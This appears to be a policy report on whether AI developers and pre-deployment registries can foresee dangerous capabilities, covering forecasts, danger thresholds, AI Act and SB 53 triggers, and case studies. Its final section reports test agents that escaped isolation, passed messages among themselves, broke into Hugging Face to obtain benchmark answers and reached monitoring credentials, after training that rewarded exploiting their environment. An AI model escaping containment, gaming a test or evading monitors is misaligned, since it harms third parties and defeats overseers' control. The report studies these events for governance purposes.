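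This method works only if small models sometimes succeed. A model that never solves a problem has a pass rate of zero, whose logarithm is infinite, so there is no curve to extend. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its forecast was very accurate for the group whose results it displayed and nearly as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

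Developers can forecast how quickly a weak skill will improve by extending the curve from smaller models. This method can't predict skills that the smaller models lack entirely, which also matter to people worried about dangerous capabilities. It can even get the direction of change wrong. The Hindsight Neglect test requires models to judge whether a bet was sensible given what the gambler knew at the time, regardless of the result. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 got nearly every question right.

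This fits what Ganguli and colleagues had found a year earlier and shows how narrow the developers' advantage in forecasting is. A regulator could not have used OpenAI's accurate forecast of GPT-4's average performance to judge whether the model was a cause for concern.

OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions for a range of capabilities before training large models, and that it hoped others would do the same. Developers have rarely published such predictions since. If they had done so regularly, the predictions would now be the best available evidence on whether companies can foresee dangerous capabilities.

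### Google DeepMind's dated forecasts

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer to a public forecast of danger in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, hacking, self-proliferation (obtaining money and computers and copying themselves without help) and reasoning about themselves. They found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities. They also had professional forecasters predict when future models would do well on these tests, and the median dates ranged from 2025 to 2029.

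Each forecast date is tied to an existing test, so anyone can check it. Because the dates are medians, one capability arriving early would not prove the forecasters wrong, but if nearly all of them did, it would be good evidence that the forecasters had underestimated how fast AI would progress.

The hacking capability has clearly arrived, and it did so in the first half of the forecast range. In 2025 DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached its alert level for hacking, which the company sets below its danger threshold. By spring 2026 Claude Mythos Preview could take over AISI's simulated company network. Self-proliferation has arrived in part. In AISI's tests of the separate skills a model would need to copy itself, success rates rose from around 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, but the tasks were simplified and the setting was controlled. Nobody can count the predictions with later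 dates as false alarms before 2029.

The published dates came from outside forecasters, not from the researchers who knew what DeepMind planned to train. The dates are therefore better evidence that a developer can write questions that can be scored than that it can predict the answers.

### Warnings about biology and hacking

OpenAI and Anthropic have set danger thresholds in advance and promised stronger safeguards for models that cross them. The highest rating OpenAI has given a model so far is "High", which means in biology that the model could meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat, and in cyber security that it could remove the bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks. Anthropic's equivalent for biological and similar weapons is a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. Both companies warned the public that a threshold was near.

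| Date of warning | Prediction | What happened | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic: substantial probability that its next model would need Level 3 safeguards | It applied them to Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 | 87 days |
| 25 February 2025 | OpenAI: its models were close to High in biology and would cross soon | It treated ChatGPT agent as High on 17 July 2025 | 142 days |
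| 18 June 2025 | OpenAI: upcoming models would reach High in biology | The same rating | 29 days |
| 10 December 2025 | OpenAI: any new model could reach High in cyber security | It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High on 5 February 2026 | 57 days |

All four warnings came true, but the companies were predicting their own decisions. OpenAI did not have definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, or that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate a cyberattack from start to finish. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold either, but it adopted the safeguards because it could not rule that out, as it had been able to do for every earlier model. In each case, therefore, a company predicted that it would soon be unable to rule out dangerous capabilities. Such a prediction is useful, but it is easier to get right than a prediction of harm.

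On this narrower question, the developer did better than outsiders. Forecasters in the AI Digest survey had put the chance of a higher OpenAI rating for biological and similar risks in 2025 at 30%. By late February, OpenAI was saying publicly that it expected its models to reach the higher rating in biology. OpenAI probably did better because it had tested how close its models were, while the forecasters had to guess.

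It is less clear whether the biological danger was real. In one of Anthropic's own trials, people who planned a simulated attack with Opus 4's help scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. But in Active Site's laboratory trial that summer, novices with language models did no better than those without. Writing a plan is much easier than producing a virus. Anthropic's caution was still reasonable, because the laboratory results did not exist in May 2025 and the burden of the safeguards was small compared with the harm an epidemic would cause.

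OpenAI published the cyber notice 57 days before its own rating, but too late to warn of the first serious use of such capabilities, the Chinese-linked spying campaign that Anthropic had disclosed about a month earlier. OpenAI based the notice partly on scores in hacking competitions, which had risen from 27% for its best model in August 2025 to 76% in November.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme with up to $100 million in usage credits, so that they could secure their software first.

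The direction of progress had been visible for months. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that models had shown sophisticated cyber skills throughout 2025 and that Claude Opus 4.6 had made a notable jump in February 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* likewise describes Mythos Preview as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Anyone who followed the public tests in March would have expected a model that was better at hacking before the end of the year.

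Few people would have expected a model as good at cyber tasks as Mythos Preview in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber tests into one index and extrapolated the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, which pointed to a model this capable in November 2026. The 90% interval was three to 13 months, or July 2026 to May 2027. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also ahead of the trend, by about three months.

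That result applies mainly to writing exploits, which turn a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI was much less certain whether Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also brought a surge of spending, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for the search. The start-up AISLE says even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited code library already checked with other AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

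In *Claude Mythos #3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disputes that there was a break in the trend, arguing that the jump disappears after accounting for the time that had passed and the developer's renewed ability to build larger models. Epoch AI plotted scores against dates, so a jump caused by size would still look like a break on its graph. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic had an advantage over outside forecasters because it chose the model's size before training, while they could only guess it.

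There is little public sign that Anthropic used that advantage to predict the jump. In autumn 2025 it said AI's impact on cyber security was at an inflection point, but it gave no date or size for what would follow. At the launch it said it had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for these skills, which had come from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Ganguli and colleagues had described this kind of surprise four years earlier.

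A company that tested only an unfinished version of its model could still underestimate the version it later released to users. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal version, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, from the much stronger version that Glasswing's members received. Several older tests showed little difference between the two versions, because the best models already scored near the maximum.

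### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because models could then improve faster than people can understand or control them. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the policy's two ways of reaching the threshold. The first is for a single model to be able to replace all the company's researchers and engineers at competitive cost. The second is for the pace of Anthropic's progress to double, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have at the earlier pace. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even more acceleration. It is enough for Anthropic to "observe or expect" all this.

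Over 2026 the company's position moved from reassurance to a declaration that it had crossed the line:

| Date | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, public risk report | Research is faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Anthropic, private version | Best estimate just below 2; plausibly above it |
| 26 October | Anthropic, share prospectus | It might notice an acceleration only after it had happened |
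| 2 November | Anthropic, first amendment | This had already happened; it might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July |
| 10 November | Anthropic, second amendment | It had met the threshold, based on what it expected |

Anthropic's admission of 2 November is the most direct evidence here about a developer's foresight. The company had complete access to its own data but failed to recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. In August, according to SiliconANGLE, it was already less sure that it remained below the threshold, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described signs of faster automated research and an unreleased model that seemed more powerful than Mythos.

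METR worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). It estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

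A threshold of two lies well inside that interval, so the data could not settle whether Anthropic had crossed it. People who had seen much the same evidence reached different conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra read the same assessment and concluded that Anthropic's progress had already crossed the threshold.

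Anthropic's decision to rely on expectations makes sense. Benchmark scores arrive months after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear trend will always act late. Zinner notes that the filing's determination about where the research was heading was also compatible with the 9 November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic judged that this one model had probably not met the threshold.

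Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecast because the company did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw forecasts of future models' results, but Anthropic removed them from the published assessment. If the company had released even one number with a date, such as an expected score for its next model, outsiders could have checked it within months.

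Anthropic was late to recognise the acceleration, but still seems to have done so earlier than most outsiders, who lacked its data. Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times the earlier pace in 2026. About six weeks before METR published, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

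### Alarm and reassurance

Critics have long suspected that developers exaggerate danger to advertise their products. Within days of GPT-2's announcement, Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) described a largely negative reaction from academic specialists in language processing, who argued that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to get media attention. Seven years later, Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted an expert who thought Mythos "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders could not evaluate it.

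Others accuse the companies of making the danger sound smaller than it is. Anthropic was preparing to go public in autumn 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that its prospectus barely mentioned existential risk and treated controlling AI as a routine problem. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, makes a more specific charge about the August risk report. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97, which the public version had presented as less than two. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

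A company can profit from either message, so readers can't tell from its motives alone which way a statement is slanted. Independent tests are a better guide. AISI and Epoch AI both confirmed that Mythos Preview was a large advance in carrying out attacks, so the charge of hype is wrong about that ability, but it is partly justified for Anthropic's claims about finding flaws. OpenAI's critics were closer to the truth about the immediate danger of GPT-2, but OpenAI later published evidence that undercut its own warning, which suggests that it wanted more than publicity.

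There is better evidence that reassurances were slanted. The difference between 1.97 and two is tiny, but "less than two" meant that Anthropic stayed below its threshold. METR (2026) had already found in May that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was low. That conclusion rested partly on a staff survey with too few participants and imprecise questions. Both weaknesses favoured the company, and identifying them required an evaluator with access to private material or the time to go through the argument.

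Developers' incentives also depend on the kind of document. A developer that admits in a risk report to crossing its own threshold takes on extra work, while one that leaves a known danger out of a share prospectus can face lawsuits from investors. Anthropic reported the acceleration as below the threshold in a risk report and above it in a prospectus, less than three months apart. New data may explain the change, but the incentives had also reversed.

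*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Holding back products that customers would pay for is good evidence that Anthropic takes its own forecast seriously, but not that the forecast is accurate. To judge its accuracy, outsiders would still need to see the forecast's numbers before the models exist.

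## What pre-deployment registries ask for

Anthropic could withhold its forecasts of future models because no law required it to publish them. A pre-deployment registry would give officials some of the information that developers now keep private, but only about systems that meet its registration trigger. Every such trigger is a forecast of which systems will be dangerous, even when the law defines it as a number or a list.

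### Two proposals

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), an early proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would require developers of the largest generative models to tell the government, in confidence, each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. It would be illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model, so customers would help with enforcement by asking for proof of registration. Registration would bring no other duties at first.

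Hadfield and colleagues proposed a registration threshold "near and slightly above" the capabilities of GPT-4, then the strongest model available, on the assumption that weaker models could safely go unregistered. But they also wrote that large models have emergent capabilities that nobody can predict. If so, a developer can't know whether a new model exceeds the threshold until it has trained and tested the model. Officials who want earlier notice need something they can measure in advance, such as the model's size.

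Proponents of a registry expected it to be useful even if the trigger for registration was imprecise. They reasoned that nearly everyone who complied would mean no harm, so anyone caught avoiding registration would deserve a closer look. This is a reasonable way to find a company that secretly trains large models. It wouldn't have found the criminals who used Claude for extortion in 2025, because they were Anthropic's customers and Anthropic would have registered the model.

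McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked out a more detailed version for the research group Convergence Analysis. They would have preferred a trigger that relied on tests for dangerous capabilities, but judged the tests too immature and used proxies. In their example, a developer would register a model before giving the public access if it met any one of four conditions:

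- Training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- The training data contained at least 10¹⁴ tokens (words or pieces of words).
- The model uses at least 10¹² parameters while running.
- Training took at least 10²³ operations, and the model either learned mainly from data on a high-risk subject or had shown that it could make dangerous work in that subject easier. The subjects are nuclear, chemical and biological technology, hacking, and self-replication or self-improvement.

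The size, data and computing conditions overlap. A common rule of thumb puts the computing power needed for training at about six operations per parameter per token:

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. The largest known training set at the time had about 16 trillion tokens. A model with a trillion parameters and that much data would take 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, almost exactly the computing threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters and 100 trillion tokens would take only 6 × 10²⁵, so the data condition alone would catch it.

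McKernon and colleagues chose thresholds that excluded every model deployed before January 2024 but would probably capture the next generation. They reasoned that existing models had caused no major harm, so a registry should start just above them. This implies a forecast that serious danger would begin about one generation later. They accepted that officials would have to keep revising the thresholds.

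They also accepted that a model could do harm before release, for example if somebody stole it or its developer lost control of it during testing, but still put registration just before public deployment. Earlier entries would be less reliable and would include many models that developers never released.

To reduce paperwork, developers could group similar models into a family and submit a full entry only when a version exceeded the family's best by, say, 20%. Officials would need to measure that increase from the last full entry. Otherwise, a developer could double a model's size in five steps of 15% without submitting another full entry.

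Under a 2019 mayoral order, New York City keeps a register of algorithmic tools its agencies use to make decisions affecting the public. Agencies report tools they already have, so the register requires no prediction, but it also provides no advance warning.

Governments that want a warning have used four kinds of trigger, each with its own assumption about where danger comes from:

| Trigger | Example | What its authors assumed |
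|---|---|---|
| Training compute | European Union (EU) AI Act; California's SB 53 | The models that take the most computing power to train are the most dangerous |
| Listed uses | The AI Act's high-risk annex | Danger depends on what a system is for, and its developer knows what that is |
| Listed risks | The EU's code of practice; China's filing system | Officials can name the harms to check for |
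| Developer judgement | SB 53's reports on internal use | Developers will recognise danger in their own models and report it |

### Training compute

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the notice can arrive months before release. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

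By the rule of thumb, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Using 20 trillion tokens instead would raise the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵ and put the model over the threshold, though the two models might have very similar capabilities.

The Act allows for such errors. A developer can argue that its model is exceptionally safe for its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as risky based on evidence such as its benchmark results or number of users. The Commission can also move the threshold. These provisions make the original guess less important, but somebody still has to notice a dangerous small model before the Commission can designate it.

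President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. It set a lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because a small specialised model can still be dangerous. No existing model had reached the higher threshold by September 2024, according to McKernon and colleagues. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

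California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning. Developers above the threshold must publish a report on each new model by its release date. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this approach, in which companies write and publish their own safety frameworks. SB 53 gives less warning than a registry would, because state officials might not see the report on a new model before the public does.

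A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a dangerous ability by two-thirds each year. If it takes 10²⁶ operations now, it will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and drop below the EU's threshold soon afterwards. Meanwhile, cheaper hardware will let more companies train ordinary models above the threshold. The registry would then miss more of the dangerous systems and flag more harmless ones.

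*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. SB 53 partly does this through its revenue test. Under the paper's proposal, officials would not have to predict which of a company's models will be dangerous, and the rules could cover models used only internally. But officials would still be predicting that the danger will come from large companies, so they could miss a small laboratory with a specialised biology model.

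### Listed uses

An annex to the AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, policing, migration, and justice and elections. Developers of most such systems must enter them in an EU database before putting them on the market. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on the purpose its developer states. An employer who turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for rejecting job applicants therefore takes on the developer's legal duties.

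A developer can declare that a system within the eight areas is not high-risk if it does only minor work, such as sorting files, but must still register it. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement in November 2025, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, kept it and shortened the registration form. These entries matter for measuring accuracy because, unlike an open-ended scan, they record systems that developers considered and judged not to be high-risk.

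There are few registrations to count so far, because the same regulation postponed the high-risk rules. It delayed them by 16 months, to December 2027, for systems on the list of uses, and by a year, to August 2028, for AI in regulated products, because official standards and national regulators weren't ready. The delay covers the article that classifies systems as high-risk, so in practice the duty to register them is delayed too. The boundaries of the list were also still unsettled that summer. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the Commission issued new draft guidelines at that time on which systems count as high-risk.

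### How the AI Act had to be rewritten

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, regulated AI systems almost entirely by their use. It banned four practices, including social scoring by public authorities, and set detailed requirements for systems on its high-risk list. Makers of chatbots and people who published deepfakes would have to disclose that AI was involved. The draft added no new requirements for most other systems.

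This worked for a program that screens job applications, because its developer knows what it is for. A large language model can screen applications, write software and give medical advice, and its developer may not know which of these a customer wants. The draft had no rules for such a model. OpenAI had been offering GPT-3 to outside developers for ten months by then, so the Commission had overlooked the importance of a kind of model that already existed.

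Governments and the European Parliament spent more than two years trying to repair the draft:

- In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the member states' negotiations, proposed leaving general-purpose systems outside the high-risk rules unless somebody gave them a listed purpose.
- In December 2022, six days after the launch of ChatGPT, the member states agreed almost the opposite. Some high-risk requirements would apply to any general-purpose system that people could use in a listed way, with the details to follow later.
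- In June 2023 Parliament voted for separate duties on "foundation models", including an entry in a public database. Hadfield and colleagues objected to the public entry a month later, because they wanted to protect trade secrets.
- In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on the models themselves.
- In December 2023 negotiators agreed on documentation duties for nearly all general-purpose models and extra duties for those above 10²⁵ operations.

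The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, more than four years after the first draft, and the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. CSIS says the EU "scrambled" to modify the Act. That is a fair description of 2023, but member states had been discussing how to regulate these models for a year before ChatGPT's release.

The eight areas in the drafters' list of uses remained in the final law with fairly small changes. But the drafters had wrongly assumed that every system has a purpose its developer can state. Adding more uses to the list would not have corrected this, so lawmakers had to add a different kind of trigger.

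### Changing the lists

The Commission can now add a high-risk use without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas and only if the use is at least as risky as those already listed. Parliament or the member states then have three months to object, and can extend that period. The Commission must review the list every year. Adding a ninth area or banning a use requires a new law.

The Commission appears not to have added any high-risk uses so far. The two additions since 2024 are bans introduced by the amending law of July 2026. They cover AI systems that make realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Euronews (2026) reported that negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May. The bans have applied since 2 December, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide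 from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

European police had described such tools in 2020. The 2021 draft covered deepfakes but only required people to label them, which does nothing for a woman whose face appears in a pornographic video. After the Grok scandal, the EU brought a ban into effect in only about 11 months, partly because a bill to simplify the AI Act was already going through. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* quotes one of Parliament's negotiators calling the ban "a key part of the Parliament's mandate".

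The ban leaves part of the forecasting to developers. Companies may not sell a tool intended for making this material, or offer a general image tool without reasonable safeguards if such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible". Developers must therefore think about misuse before release, but they don't have to tell anyone what they concluded. The European Union also limited the ban on adult material to images that show intimate parts or explicit activity. It would not cover a tool that puts a real woman in a bikini, and Grok's users made many such images.

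### Listed risks

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with models above the computing threshold must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, and normally report their findings to the Commission's AI Office by the time they release the model.

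The code defines manipulation as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. This describes propaganda well but is a poor description of a lonely teenager coming to depend on a chatbot, so the four fixed entries leave out emotional dependence, which was also the clearest omission from the earlier misuse lists. A signatory could still identify this risk in its open-ended search, but only if it thought to look for it.

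Since 2022, China has required companies to file algorithms with the government if their services have "public opinion properties" or can mobilise society. McKernon and colleagues describe the registry's main purpose as managing AI's effect on public opinion. Companies that recommend content with an algorithm file within ten working days after launch, so their filings give no advance warning. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must pass a security assessment and file before launch.

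The national standard for that assessment, which took effect in November 2025, lists 31 content risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services. Companies must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers every risk. They then test the model on at least 1,000 of these, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

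The Chinese list has some advantages over the European one. It includes damage to people's mental health and misuse of their likeness, both of which turned out to be serious problems. It also sets a pass mark, so outsiders with the test results could check the decision. But it covers only what a model writes or draws, so it could miss an agent that breaks into a network, which may produce no objectionable text.

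### Developer judgement

Regulators can avoid predicting dangers by asking developers to do it. SB 53 requires large developers to set their own thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and explain how they will tell whether a model has reached them. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, an autonomous cyberattack or crime, or a model that escapes its developer's control. Emotional dependence again falls outside the definition, as does almost any harm that affects people one at a time.

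Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule. The summaries can reach officials well before a model's release, since a company may use a model for months before selling it.

The trigger depends on how the company interprets its own results, so even an honest developer can report too late. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for accelerated research, but METR thought it had plausibly crossed that threshold by July. A dishonest developer could set a threshold so high that it never has to report, although critics could see this if the framework were published.

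### What is pending in the United States

Federal checks before release are still voluntary. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the think tank Third Way that argues for mandatory checks, points out that developers can withdraw at any time and that the government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a budget of only $15 million. Its main example is from 12 June 2026, when the government used an export control order to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in earlier tests. The government was in effect acting on a competitor's complaint, since nobody had systematically compared Fable 5 with other models.

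Leading developers agreed to outside scrutiny under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since given them until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hiring an auditor doesn't oblige a company to pass an audit before each release.

Three bills would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block a dangerous model.

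| Bill | Before release | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval for each advanced model | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Tests against government safety standards, before internal use as well as public release | Government evaluators inside the company |

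The original FRONTIER Act of July set requirements that varied with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The requirements included audits, risk-management frameworks and model cards (published descriptions of a model). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Its licensing system would depend least on predicting which advanced models are dangerous, because every advanced model would need approval, but lawmakers would still have to define which models count as advanced.

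The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would include mandatory safety frameworks and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Its testing before internal use would give officials earlier warning than the other two bills would. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If the length of the tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, as METR measured in November, it would grow 32-fold in that time, and lawmakers would have written the trigger for much weaker systems than the ones it first applied to.

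## Which dangerous systems a registry would have flagged in time

To help judge the four triggers, the table below applies them to six systems whose effects are already known. The table is a reconstruction, not a record of any regulator's decisions, and it applies the rules of December 2026 even to older systems.

We use the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations as the test for training compute, the AI Act's high-risk areas and bans for listed uses, the four fixed entries in the EU's code of practice for listed risks, and what the company knew or said at the time for developer judgement. A warning counts as usable only if officials would have learned about the specific danger before it caused harm, so an entry that records only the existence of a large model doesn't count.

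| Case | Training compute | Listed uses | Listed risks | Developer judgement | Usable warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | No | No | No | No | None |
| Grok's image editing, December 2025 | Perhaps, for size only | Only under the ban that took effect in December 2026 | Doubtful | No | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Almost certainly, for size only | No | Yes, hacking | Yes | About two months before the public had a similar model |
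| JADEPUFFER, a ransomware attack by an AI agent, June 2026 | The model perhaps, the attack no | No | The model perhaps, the attack no | No | None |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face by agents under test, July 2026 | Only if the duty starts before release | No | Only if the duty starts before release | OpenAI saw signs 46 days earlier but did not stop the tests | None |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, October 2026 | Unclear | No | Yes, hacking | Yes | 12 days before anyone could download it |

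Officials would have had a usable warning in two of the six cases, both times because the developer had tested its own model and published the results. The cases were chosen to test the triggers in different ways, so they can't be used to estimate the share of dangerous systems a registry would flag.

ChatGPT would have fallen far below the compute trigger. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. OpenAI never published the figure for the later model behind ChatGPT, but even ten times as much would be only about a third of the EU's threshold. A lower threshold would not have helped much, because officials would have read about a modest improvement on a model that customers had been using for more than two years. The important change was a free chat window that anyone could use. The Commission can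 also designate a model because it has many users, but only after it has gained them.

The Grok case was a failure to act on a known danger, since the EU banned such tools only after the scandal. In August 2026 the Commission gave a slightly longer list of large-scale risks that added threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). That heading covers sexual images of real people, but it also covers many other things, and it would probably not alert a developer that had not already considered that its tool might undress people.

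Whoever ran JADEPUFFER would not have registered it. A registry might have listed the model the attacker used, but the same entry would have covered all the model's legitimate customers.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is harder to classify. Its developer, Moonshot, removed cyberattack material from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%. Moonshot had therefore recognised the danger and reduced it a little. It launched the model on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. A developer can withdraw a hosted model, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of ChatGPT, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. A flag could therefore have led to more than advice only during those 12 days, and even then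 it would have been of little use to European or American officials, who have no power over what a Chinese company uploads.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had spent a weekend inside part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an autonomous AI agent system ran from start to finish, leaving more than 17,000 recorded events. The intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public. It reported the attack to law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the agents, but thought it might be either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open model without any.

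Five days later OpenAI said that the agents were its own. It had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of the safeguards in customers' versions to see the models' full ability. The agents were kept in an isolated environment with no direct internet access, but they got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They then worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI found that the agents had pursued a narrow goal to an extreme, and it found no malicious aim.

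The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows that the trouble had started two months before the break-in:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training try to get around the block on internet access and begin leaving each other messages on a shared internal service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; around this time an internal team notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
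| 4–7 July | The agents' activity knocks the shared service offline; OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents get out again by a different route |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to connect the two cases |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrative control over several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They also attacked their own developer, OpenAI. They could read 956 secrets stored in its systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

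The break-in therefore came 46 days after OpenAI noticed that agents were reaching the internet, and 14 days after the June alert. OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The incident responders had not understood the significance of the messages the agents were leaving each other. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed.

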